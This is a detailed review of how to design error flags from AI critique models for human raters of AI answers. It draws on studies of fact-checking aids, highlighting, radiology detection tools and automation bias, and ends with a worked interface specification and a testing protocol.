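The flag is worth showing when this is above zero, that is, when *P* exceeds (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose checking a flag takes three minutes and a false alarm does damage equivalent to another five. If catching a grave error saves an hour, the flag needs more than about a 12% chance of being right, but if catching a minor error saves five minutes, it needs more than an 80% chance.

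Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision in their code review tool, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. After deployment, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The researchers recommend favoring recall for automated checks during a model's training, where false alarms don't take up anyone's attention. Flags in a rating interface are closer to code review because people have to read them, although paid raters often can't turn them off and may instead start dismissing them unread.

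The formula treats each flag separately, but time spent on one flag reduces the time available for everything else. Suppose a rater has 20 minutes for the forty-sentence answer with eight errors, and needs one minute to check an unflagged sentence or confirm a true flag. Clearing a false flag takes two minutes, because the rater has to rule out the alleged problem. Without flags, the rater can check half of the sentences and finds four errors on average.

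| Setting | Flags | True flags | Minutes needed for all flags | Errors found through flags | Errors found elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Strict | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Medium | 10 | 6 | 14 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Loose | 20 | 7 | 33 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

The loose setting has the highest recall, but the rater finds hardly more errors than without flags because there isn't time to check every flag. Listing the most suspicious passages first would recover most of the loss. The rater would then check the medium setting's ten flags before the doubtful ones and find about 6.3 errors. The best setting therefore depends on both the detector and how much time raters have.

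False flags can also make people miss more in the unflagged areas. Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with four different sets of marks. The sets combined a recall of 90% or 50% with an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. With high recall and few false marks, the radiologists performed significantly better than without marks. As the marks became less accurate, the radiologists' performance fell, and they missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas. Poller and colleagues also found that their reader detected fewer unmarked abnormalities when the number of false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image.

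These mammogram results suggest that false flags make people check unflagged areas less carefully, whereas the experiments on alarms suggested that false flags might make raters distrust the system and check unflagged text more carefully. Perhaps the extra marks drew more attention away from the unflagged areas than distrust added.

Because of these effects, raising recall can change the other quantities in the break-even rule. Suppose a strict setting has 60% recall, and raters accept 90% of the correct flags and find 40% of the unflagged errors. They then find 70% of all errors. A looser setting raises recall to 75%, but if the additional false flags lead raters to accept only 75% of the correct flags and find only 20% of the unflagged errors, they find 61% of all errors.

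Raters may also accept a false flag and mark down a correct answer. In the study of 19 radiologists, only about 18 of the program's 340 marks were at the site of a cancer. All 19 radiologists called back more patients when they saw the marks, and the share of healthy women they called back rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Across all readings, the marks added 118 false alarms and 58 correct detections. About a quarter of the cases had cancer. In ordinary screening, where almost no patients have cancer, there would be many more false alarms for each added detection. Likewise, flags that are tolerable on error-filled answers from a weak model may do more harm than good on answers from a strong one, because most of the strong model's text is correct and could be wrongly flagged.

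### How reliable a highlight needs to be

In visual search research, cue validity is the probability that a highlighted item is the one a person is looking for. *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition* (Conejo, 1998) reviews several experiments on how validity affects search. In one, Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989) asked people to find a word among other words. The highlight was on the correct word either 25% or 75% of the time, and people were slower at 25%. The researchers proposed that people check the highlighted words first, then search the whole display, and go back to the highlighted words before deciding that the target word is absent.

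Fisher and Tan (1989) tested highlights that were right half the time (50% validity) and found that they never made people faster than a plain display and sometimes made them slower. The same people then did the task with highlights that were always right. They found correctly highlighted targets faster in this version, which suggests that they hadn't always checked the highlighted item first when it was right only half the time. If they had, they should have found those targets equally quickly in both versions.

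Imperfect highlights seem to be more useful on complex displays, because searching without help takes longer. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested highlights on Space Shuttle information displays in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*. On the original, poorly organized displays, correct highlights sped up search, and Conejo reports that wrong ones did little harm. On redesigned, clearer displays, highlighting that was correct half the time made no significant difference. Conejo concluded from this research that highlights should be correct at least 50% of the time.

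In her own experiment, eighteen pilots flew simulated approaches with an electronic map that highlighted the correct target 60% of the time. Correct highlights did not significantly improve performance over a plain map, and wrong ones worsened it. She therefore gave stricter advice, which was to avoid highlighting targets unless the highlighting could be guaranteed to be accurate.

People can also ignore highlights that carry no information. Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003), in *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*, asked eight students to find a particular aircraft among nine on a cockpit display. About half of the symbols were brighter than the rest, but brightness was unrelated to which aircraft was the target, and it did not affect how quickly the students found the target.

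None of these thresholds translates directly into a minimum precision for flags. When a display has one target and one highlight, precision and recall are the same number, so a 50% threshold can't show which of them matters more. The search also ends when the person finds the target, whereas a rater who confirms a flagged error still has to look for others.

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied the quality of highlights in ordinary text. They had 1,337 crowd workers answer a yes-or-no question about each document, such as whether a product review was about a book or whether a research abstract described a study of older adults. Earlier workers had supplied highlights by marking the passages that supported their answers. Two researchers then judged which highlights were useful and added missing ones so that each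 document could be shown with either useful or useless highlights.

Each worker saw a set in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights. In the remaining documents, the highlights were irrelevant or pointed towards the wrong answer. One further group saw no highlights, and another saw a combined version in which words that more people had marked appeared in a stronger colour.

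Workers were never significantly more accurate with highlights than with plain text. Without highlights, median accuracy was 67% on each of two sets of abstracts and 94% on the reviews. When all the highlights were useful, it was 78% on one set of abstracts, but accuracy on that set didn't differ significantly between the groups. The medians for the other set and the reviews were the same as without highlights.

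Bad highlights made workers less accurate. On the reviews, workers whose highlights were useful in only a third of documents were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one with no highlights. On the abstracts about technology for social interaction, workers with only useless highlights were less accurate than those with only useful ones.

The main benefit was speed. Median decision time on the reviews fell from 15.6 seconds without highlights to 9.5 seconds when every highlight was useful. A second experiment used long abstracts, 83% of which had useful highlights. When each page contained six abstracts, highlighting cut the median time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, or 44%. When workers had more pages with fewer abstracts on each, it cut the time by 34%. Median accuracy was 67% in every group. Highlighting also made workers more willing to do the longer pages. Of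 those assigned to them, 41% took on the task with highlights and 23% without, so the two groups may have differed in commitment.

Workers whose highlights were always useless were surprisingly fast, with a median time of 18.5 seconds on the technology abstracts, compared with 32.5 seconds for workers without highlights. They were also faster overall than workers whose highlights were useful a third of the time. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that they learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere. That would explain why they were faster than workers with mixed highlights, who could neither trust nor dismiss the highlights, but not why they were faster than workers with plain text. Some of them may have read less carefully.

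A third experiment used highlights from three language-processing programs. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task, and they didn't significantly improve accuracy either. One program always selected a passage, even when the document contained nothing relevant, which could then mislead workers.

These highlights pointed to evidence for an answer, not to possible errors. The time savings are therefore less encouraging for rating, because a worker who finds the sentence that settles a yes-or-no question can reasonably stop reading. If flags cut a rater's time by 44%, the designer should suspect that the rater is skipping unflagged text. The gains were clearest when 66% to 100% of documents had useful highlights. That range is a sensible first target for flag precision, but it is not a tested minimum.

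### Controlling the number of flags

The simplest control is a limit on the number of flags per document. Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004), in *Computer-aided detection schemes*, tested this with a detection program on 500 sets of mammograms, 300 of which showed a cancerous mass. A limit of two marks per set almost halved false marks, from 0.4 to 0.21 per image, while the number of masses the program found fell only from 237 to 220. Lowering the cut-off for a mark then restored the original recall, with a quarter fewer false marks than without the limit.

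A fixed limit is riskier for text, because a poor answer may contain many errors. With a limit of two flags, recall on an answer with eight errors could not exceed 25%, and raters would get the least help with the worst answers. A limit that grows with the answer's length would reduce the problem, but an answer with many errors for its length would still get too few flags.

A cut-off on a well-calibrated score adapts better. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the passages that score 0.7 are wrong. The designer can then set the cut-off at the lowest acceptable probability, calculated with the formula from Trębacz and colleagues. SpanUQ, the system by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 that predicts how often the model's repeated answers would fail to support it. The prediction's average error was between 0.11 and 0.13 across five language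 models. Among the claims that people checked for that study, the share of contradicting answers was fairly close to the share of errors, so the score could serve as a rough probability of error. It would still be too low for falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, and a designer would have to recheck the calibration for each new model or subject.

Critique models need a different control, because they write comments rather than score every sentence. The critique model behind CriticGPT was cautious by default, and McAleese and colleagues developed a method called Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques from it without retraining. It uses a reward model trained on contractors' judgements of critique quality, and works as follows:

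1. The program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage from the answer, and the critic continues with a comment on it. It does this four times, producing four draft critiques.
2. The reward model scores the drafts, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each draft if it contains no quotation, then makes the critic quote another passage. Four new continuations of each draft give eight longer critiques.
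4. The program selects the best two again and repeats the process until it has completed four rounds. The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of: reward score + length modifier × number of highlights.

A higher length modifier favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 3.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 2.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 3.2 and 2.9, and the program picks the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 3.6 and 3.9, and it picks the long one. McAleese and colleagues tried settings that averaged two, three, four and five highlights per critique, and used the setting with four for most of their results.

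Every draft in the search has to begin with a quotation, so even an answer with no errors will get at least one highlight unless the designer adds a separate step that can reject the whole critique. The researchers didn't use the search when they looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless.

Newer critics can be controlled more simply, through written instructions. Trębacz and colleagues changed the balance between precision and recall with instructions that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. They also improved both at once by letting the critic read the whole code base and run the code. A designer should therefore try giving the critic better sources and tools before settling for fewer flags or more false ones.

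McAleese and colleagues said they didn't know which balance would help raters most. An ideal experiment would collect separate ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, but they considered this too expensive. A designer can run a cheaper test by showing raters answers with seeded errors at two or three settings, and measuring how many flagged and unflagged errors the raters find and how long they take.

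## Choosing what to show with a flag and when

After setting the number of flags, a designer has to decide what to put beside each one, how much text it should cover, when to show it to raters and what to tell them about it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people checked a single claim or answer with an AI's help. These experiments provide useful evidence about when people rely too much on such help, but much less about how people treat unflagged text.

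### What to attach to a flag

A flag can be a bare coloured mark or come with a comment, a verdict, a confidence figure or quoted evidence. Jain and colleagues compared most of these options by showing groups of raters different parts of their AI fact-checker's output: its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

There were ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and everyone could do their own research online. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. One group had no other help. Another saw a "debate" of two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

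The table gives the share of sentences that raters judged correctly. "No clear change" means that the difference from unaided raters wasn't statistically significant.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
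| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict (two versions) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | About 45%, worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
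| Debate | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Whenever a verdict came with reasoning or a confidence figure, raters did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, but their gains on the other sentences hid this loss in the average. Only the selected quotations improved accuracy overall, and they did no measurable harm when the fact-checker was wrong. The debate may have done badly because it had twice as much text as the next longest display and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

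Raters over-relied on the fact-checker even though the researchers told them it was still learning and could make mistakes, and repeated the warning above its output. In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on the fact-checker's mistakes than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

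Every display also made raters slower than working unaided. Search results alone slowed them most, perhaps because raters had the most to read with that display.

Jain and colleagues then accepted the fact-checker's verdict on the sentences where it was more confident and used the majority vote of several raters on the other 280. This combination was 89.3% accurate over all 1,918 sentences when the raters had no help and 91.3% accurate when they saw the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Some of the gain with quotations may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

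Practice affected whether the displays helped. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 74.1% on the hard sentences. The quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced accuracy to 70.0%. A display that helps new raters may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

An earlier experiment with a weaker model had similar results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict.

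| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | – | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Explanations cut the time people took by more than half, but people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who guessed from the claim alone. One other group saw arguments for both sides, and another saw the explanation together with the passages. Both groups relied less on wrong explanations, but neither was more accurate overall than the group that saw only passages.

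A typical comment from a critique model contains a verdict and reasoning, which is close to the display that did the most harm when the fact-checker was wrong. Whether it is still worth showing depends on how often the model is right. Compared with quotations alone, the display with reasoning and a verdict gained about 7 percentage points when the fact-checker was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. It would do better overall than quotations alone if the fact-checker were right more than about 74% of the time. This estimate assumes that the gains and losses stay the same on easier sentences, but it fits the finding that some fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident.

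When flags are 60% precise, meaning that 60% of them mark real errors, the designer should attach evidence and leave out the verdict as far as possible. A flag always implies some doubt, but the designer can use its comment to name the point to check ("Who steered during the descent?") rather than to call the passage wrong. At 90% precision, a comment with both evidence and a verdict would probably improve raters' judgements on average, though they would still wrongly accept more of the false flags.

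Neither experiment provides direct evidence about displacement, because raters judged one statement at a time and had no unflagged text to neglect.

### What the mark means

A rater can easily take a support highlight, which shows where a claim comes from, as a sign that the claim is right.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) presents Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method that produces support highlights. It prompts a language model to repeat the user's question with tags around the key facts, then to answer with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. A program turns the tags into colours. If a question says that a baker has 24 rolls, the number might be yellow in both the question and the model's working.

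The researchers tested these highlights on 63 university students. Each student checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes for each, and saw either highlighted answers or the same answers with the highlights removed. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
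| Accuracy on correct answers | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights were faster and better at recognizing correct answers, but they accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% for students without highlights. The time limit probably wasn't the cause, because the average student with highlights used less than half of it. A more likely explanation is that the colours show that a number was copied correctly from the question, and students took the colours as a sign that the reasoning was correct too. For example, the 24 rolls stay yellow even if the model then adds the rolls sold instead of subtracting them. Results varied widely and the sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

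Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the highlights would still raise overall accuracy when most answers are correct, as in ordinary use. This is plausible, since their figures imply that highlights help once more than about 75% of answers are correct. But overall accuracy is the wrong target for a rater whose main job is to catch errors. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, students with highlights would reject about 140 correct answers and accept 45 wrong ones, compared with 191 and 28 without highlights.

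Marks that signal a possible error had a better effect in a translation experiment. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, developed a program that marks phrases whose meanings differ between a text and its translation. It starts with a model that scores how closely the two texts agree, then proceeds as follows:

1. The program matches phrases in one language with their counterparts in the other, such as "national anthem" in English with "chant patriotique" (patriotic song) in French.
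2. It deletes one matched pair at a time and scores the remaining texts again.
3. It highlights the pair whose removal makes the texts agree most, with a preference for short phrases.
4. It removes that pair and repeats the process until the texts agree or no deletion helps.

A rater therefore sees both parts of the suspected mismatch and knows what to compare. In the study most similar to rating, people who knew Portuguese and English checked 50 translations for serious errors. The researchers had reversed the meaning of ten by changing a word or two, such as "benefits" to "harms". Another ten contained errors such as invented or untranslated passages.

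People with highlights found significantly more of the reversed meanings, which people without them often missed entirely. The highlights made no significant difference to the other errors, which were easier to notice, or to how often a reported error was real. In a smaller study of subtle differences between English and French or Spanish, highlights improved precision and recall, though the researchers used a lenient test of significance. Agreement between raters also rose.

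One participant had found changed words that the program hadn't highlighted, and others worried that relying on the highlights would make them less aware of errors elsewhere. The researchers counted errors by type, not by whether the program had marked them, so the study can't show whether that worry was justified.

Suspicion flags and support highlights should therefore look different and appear in different places, with flags in the work being rated and support highlights in the source beside it. Copying the relevant source phrase into the flag's comment gives the rater the flagged passage and its source to compare, as in the translation study.

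### How finely to mark

A program can mark single words, whole claims or the entire answer. Finer marks seem more helpful because they narrow down where the problem is, but people can misread them.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them a language model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second saw a single uncertainty score for the answer, and a third saw a diagram of its main claim and supporting arguments, each with a score. The fourth saw a red background behind individual words, darker where the model's uncertainty about its wording was higher. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

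| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Steps in the argument | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking words in red made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. This may be because the many unmarked words looked safe, as in the headline experiments. People who saw the diagram opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the scores as a check already done. None of the displays made final answers significantly more accurate.

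The displays also differed in design and in how the model produced the scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of how finely they marked the text. Still, it doesn't support colouring individual words. A word's colour can reflect uncertainty between two synonyms, which a rater has no way to check. Some participants found the coloured words a useful guide to what to check, but others called them "visual noise".

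Marks that correspond to a checkable claim have worked better. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that marks doubtful passages of different lengths in long AI answers and lists them in order of priority. Clicking on a passage opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. The researchers compared the program with an interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

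Eighteen people used both interfaces to prepare an AI-written article for a teammate. They could check only five items in each interface, much like a rater with little time.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items with no error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Total time | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Checks that reached the right conclusion | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third wasn't. Participants said that U-Lens saved them from deciding where to start and showed which part of a sentence was in doubt. It could split one sentence about a person's legal career into separate questions about the city, the firm and the number of firms. Eight of the 18 participants complained that the explanations were excessive or repetitive, so a short comment with details on request would probably suit raters better.

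Some of the same people said they neglected the rest of the article. One said that if U-Lens didn't mark a sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked text carefully. A third spent extra effort looking for problems there. Mei and colleagues didn't count the errors that participants missed in unmarked text, so the study shows that ranked flags make five checks more useful, but not whether they lead people to miss more errors elsewhere.

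A flag should probably mark the shortest phrase that contains the whole claim. For the splashdown error, that would be "splashed down in the Atlantic", since the rater wouldn't know what to look up from "Atlantic" alone, and the whole sentence may contain several other claims. If the doubt is about how two sentences fit together, the flag should mark both.

### When to show the flags

Raters can see flags as soon as they open the answer, when they ask for them, or after recording their own judgement. The last two are forms of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice.

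In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. In three versions of the tool, people had to ask for the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these versions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

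Software developers also seem to prefer immediate help. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten developers each reviewed two proposed code changes with an AI assistant. For one change, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it gave no output until the developer asked a question. The researchers included the second version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that comments on some lines can draw reviewers away from others.

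Developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or code they didn't know well. They said it helped them understand the code faster and review it more thoroughly, although they also mentioned false alarms and doubts about trusting the AI. But Aðalsteinsson and colleagues studied preferences and didn't count the bugs that developers found. Together with the results from Buçinca and colleagues, this suggests that a designer shouldn't choose the timing by asking raters what they prefer.

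Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order directly in *Who Goes First?* Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. They saw an AI's findings either from the start or only after recording a provisional judgement. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful, but they didn't take longer overall. Delaying the AI's findings therefore weakened their influence without making the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad. A rater who has already called the Apollo answer accurate might likewise be reluctant to accept a correct flag on the launch year.

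Rating a long answer would probably take longer, because the rater first has to search all of it. The forty-sentence answer, with its eight errors and ten flags, gives a rough idea of the time needed if each check takes as long as before. In a 20-minute first review, the rater finds four errors, three of which the model has also flagged. Checking the remaining flags takes another 11 minutes and finds three more errors.

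| Procedure | Minutes | Errors found out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at once, rater stops after them | 14 | 6.0 |
| Flags at once, rater keeps checking until 20 minutes | 20 | 6.4 |
| 20-minute review first, then flags | 31 | 7.0 |
| Flags at once, rater keeps checking until 31 minutes | 31 | 7.1 |

Delaying the flags doesn't help disciplined raters, who would do at least as well with the same amount of time and the flags visible from the start. It helps the many raters who are less disciplined, because it makes them search the answer before they know where the flags are. But raters who search first take more than twice as long as those who check only the flags, and they find one more error. If they stick to their first judgement and reject one of the three correct flags that are new to them, they lose that gain.

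Delaying a flag makes most sense when recall is low or unknown, when missed errors have serious consequences, or when the developer needs a human judgement that the model hasn't influenced.

Showing flags only on request takes less time but is less predictable. Some raters will open them immediately and others never will, so the ratings will come from a mixture of procedures. Showing information on request works better for details. For example, a rater could see every flag but have to click to read the model's reasoning.

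None of these experiments measured whether delaying the marks helps people find unflagged errors in a document. The claim that it does is still an inference from what happens when the marks appear first.

### What to tell raters

General warnings that the AI can make mistakes are common but, judging by the raters in the fact-checking experiment, not enough. Raters also can't tell from them how much checking to do. Someone who knows only that a critique model is imperfect could reasonably assume that it misses one error in twenty or one in two.

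A more useful instruction gives the measured recall and how often unflagged sentences are wrong. For the forty-sentence answer, it could read: "On answers like this one, the checker finds about three in four errors. About one in fifteen unmarked sentences is wrong." The second sentence matters more because few people would work out that figure from recall. The developer has to measure both figures on similar material and update them when the model or subject changes. These averages may not hold for a particular answer, so the instruction should also name the kinds of error the model often misses.

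The interface should also show raters what the model has and hasn't checked, as Mei and colleagues recommend, although they didn't test this. If the critique model couldn't open a linked spreadsheet or read a chart, the interface should put a label such as "not examined" beside it. The label should be a neutral colour, because a warning colour would make the item look like another flagged error.

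A separate mark for verified text could make the difference between "checked and found correct" and "not flagged" even clearer, as the "TRUE" stamps did in the headline experiments. But it also makes raters more likely to skip the text it covers, so a wrong mark may hide an error, as the support highlights did for the students. A passage should get the mark only if somebody has compared it with a source, not just because a critique model found no problem.

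These instructions are sensible, but the evidence for them is indirect. None of these studies measured whether raters search the rest of the document more carefully after being told the flags' recall. Many people in the headline experiments misread missing labels despite instructions, so the figures should appear next to the flags each time, and a short question during training can check that raters understand them.

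### A worked specification

Suppose a developer wants people to check long factual answers like the one about Apollo 11 and will pay for about half an hour each. On test answers, one sentence in five is wrong, the critique model's flags have 75% recall and 60% precision, and raters working alone find half of the errors. An interface for this job could work as follows:

1. **First review.** The rater sees the whole answer in ordinary black text, without flags, for up to 20 minutes. They mark any errors they find and give a provisional score, which the interface saves. This is the best chance to catch the Atlantic splashdown, which the model missed.
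2. **Flags.** The interface then underlines the doubtful claims in one colour, with at most one flag per claim. A list at the side puts the most serious and most likely errors first. The rater's own marks stay visible in a different style.
3. **Comments.** Each flag has a one-line question and a quotation from a named source. For Armstrong's steering, the question is "Who controlled the lander in the final minutes?" There is no verdict or percentage. If precision later rises well above 75%, the developer can test full comments against this version.
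4. **Sources.** Clicking on a quotation opens the source with the relevant lines highlighted in a second colour. That colour never appears in the answer itself.
5. **Decision.** The rater chooses "error", "no error" or "can't tell" for each flag. Only then can they open the model's reasoning, and they may change their decision after reading it.
6. **Coverage.** A line above the answer gives the two figures from the sample instruction, three in four and one in fifteen. Charts or links that the model couldn't read have a grey "not examined" label. A tick appears only beside claims that a person has already checked against a source.
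7. **Omissions.** A separate box lists important facts that may be missing from the answer.
8. **Final score.** The rater confirms or changes the provisional score and can still add errors anywhere in the answer. The interface saves both scores.

For cheap, routine ratings, the developer could drop the first review and show the flags immediately, which would cut the job to roughly 15 minutes. The ratings would mostly reflect what the model flagged, and the developer should label them that way. In either version, the developer should compare the display with unaided rating again after raters have had a few months of practice, because the help that new raters need may slow down or mislead experienced ones.

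## Testing whether raters still check unflagged text

The break-even rule depends on the share of unflagged errors that raters still find when flags are on the screen. This share varies with the task, the raters and the interface, so developers have to measure it themselves rather than borrow a figure from mammography or code review. They can't get it from the records that a rating project normally keeps.

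### What totals and agreement hide

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, had 36 people correct automatic transcripts while listening to the recordings. Each person worked once without underlines, once with wavy red underlines on about 4% of the words, and once with underlines on 13% to 21%. On average they removed 47% of the errors without underlines, 48% with few and 45% with many, so the underlines made no apparent difference to the total removed.

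With few underlines, however, the odds that people changed an error were 2.64 times higher if it was underlined. The underlines may have drawn corrections away from the other errors, or the program may have underlined the most garbled words, which people would have noticed anyway. If the program underlined half of the errors, the invented figures below fit the published results under either explanation.

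| Share of errors corrected | Underlined errors | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With underlines | 60% | 36% | 48% |
| Without underlines, if they displace corrections | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Without underlines, if they mark the easier errors | 59% | 35% | 47% |

The totals are the same under both explanations, which differ only in how often people correct each kind of error without underlines. A test for displacement therefore has to compare how often raters detect the same unflagged errors with and without flags elsewhere in the document, not just compare flagged with unflagged errors on the same screen.

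Totals can also hide a severe loss in one person's performance. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected tumours, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers put boxes on 96 of the 120 real abnormalities and deliberately left the other 24 unmarked. The table shows one radiologist's results, calculated from the published percentages.

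| Abnormalities found | With boxes | Without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 95 of 96 | 79 of 96 |
| Unmarked | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| All | 97 of 120 | 95 of 120 |

This radiologist's total barely changed, although they did not report nearly all of the unmarked abnormalities. The other two found slightly more of the unmarked abnormalities with boxes than without (17 versus 14, and 13 versus 11). Three readers are too few to show how common either pattern is, and all three read with boxes first, so practice may have improved their later readings without boxes. Both this radiologist's total and an average across the three would have hidden the problem.

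Agreement between raters also doesn't show whether they check unflagged text. If an answer has ten errors and two raters working independently each find a random half, they will agree on about five of the ten, counting errors that both find and errors that both miss. If six of the errors are then flagged, and both raters confirm those six and skip the rest, they will agree on all ten. Each rater will find six errors instead of five, but neither will find any of the four unflagged errors.

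A developer also has to know in advance where the errors are. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026), two doctors reviewed videos of the small intestine. They found 98.8% of the known abnormalities with AI boxes and 86.4% without. They watched each video in full, but every abnormality they recorded with AI help had a box on it. Perhaps the boxes left almost nothing to find, since there were nearly 1,500 per video, most of them false, or perhaps the doctors stopped noticing anything without a box. This study can't show which, because the list of known abnormalities included only those found in at least one of the two readings.

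### Comparing the same errors

Researchers who know which targets a program missed can compare how often raters catch them with and without the program's marks. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with an AI system's marks. The system had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader caught 71% of these alone and 39% with the system's help. The cancers and the readers were the same both times, so neither can explain the drop.

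AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes the study as a pilot. Readers always did the unaided round first, and the system missed 14 of 40 cancers, probably far more than it would in a clinic. Readers also cleared more of the healthy women whom the system had wrongly marked, 39% instead of 21%. They may therefore have become more reluctant to call women back, which would lower detection of unmarked cancers even if they searched as carefully as before. A test of raters should count false reports in error-free unflagged text as well as missed errors, to show whether raters are reporting less of everything.

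In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson underlined doubtful words in dictated text and compared the results with plain text. According to a summary by Kuhn and colleagues, the underlining drew people's attention to some errors and away from others.

### How to run the test

A developer can test a rating interface as follows:

1. **Prepare the answers.** Collect answers like those the raters normally see, and have experts correct the errors already in them.
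2. **Seed errors.** Put several realistic errors into each answer, spread from beginning to end, some close to other errors and some far away.
3. **Generate flags.** Run the critique model on the seeded answers and keep all its flags, including the false ones.
4. **Withhold some correct flags.** Choose at random a share of the errors that the model caught, and remove their flags.
5. **Assign raters at random.** One group sees the remaining flags and the other sees none. A short unaided test beforehand lets the developer balance skill between the groups.
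6. **Compare.** Calculate how often each group finds the errors whose flags were withheld.

The fourth step matters because the errors a critique model misses may also be hard for people to find. If raters find only 10% of them without help, flags elsewhere in the text can't lower that rate by much. Withholding flags at random leaves some errors of ordinary difficulty unmarked. The developer should still report results for the model's own misses separately, since those are the unflagged errors raters will face in real work.

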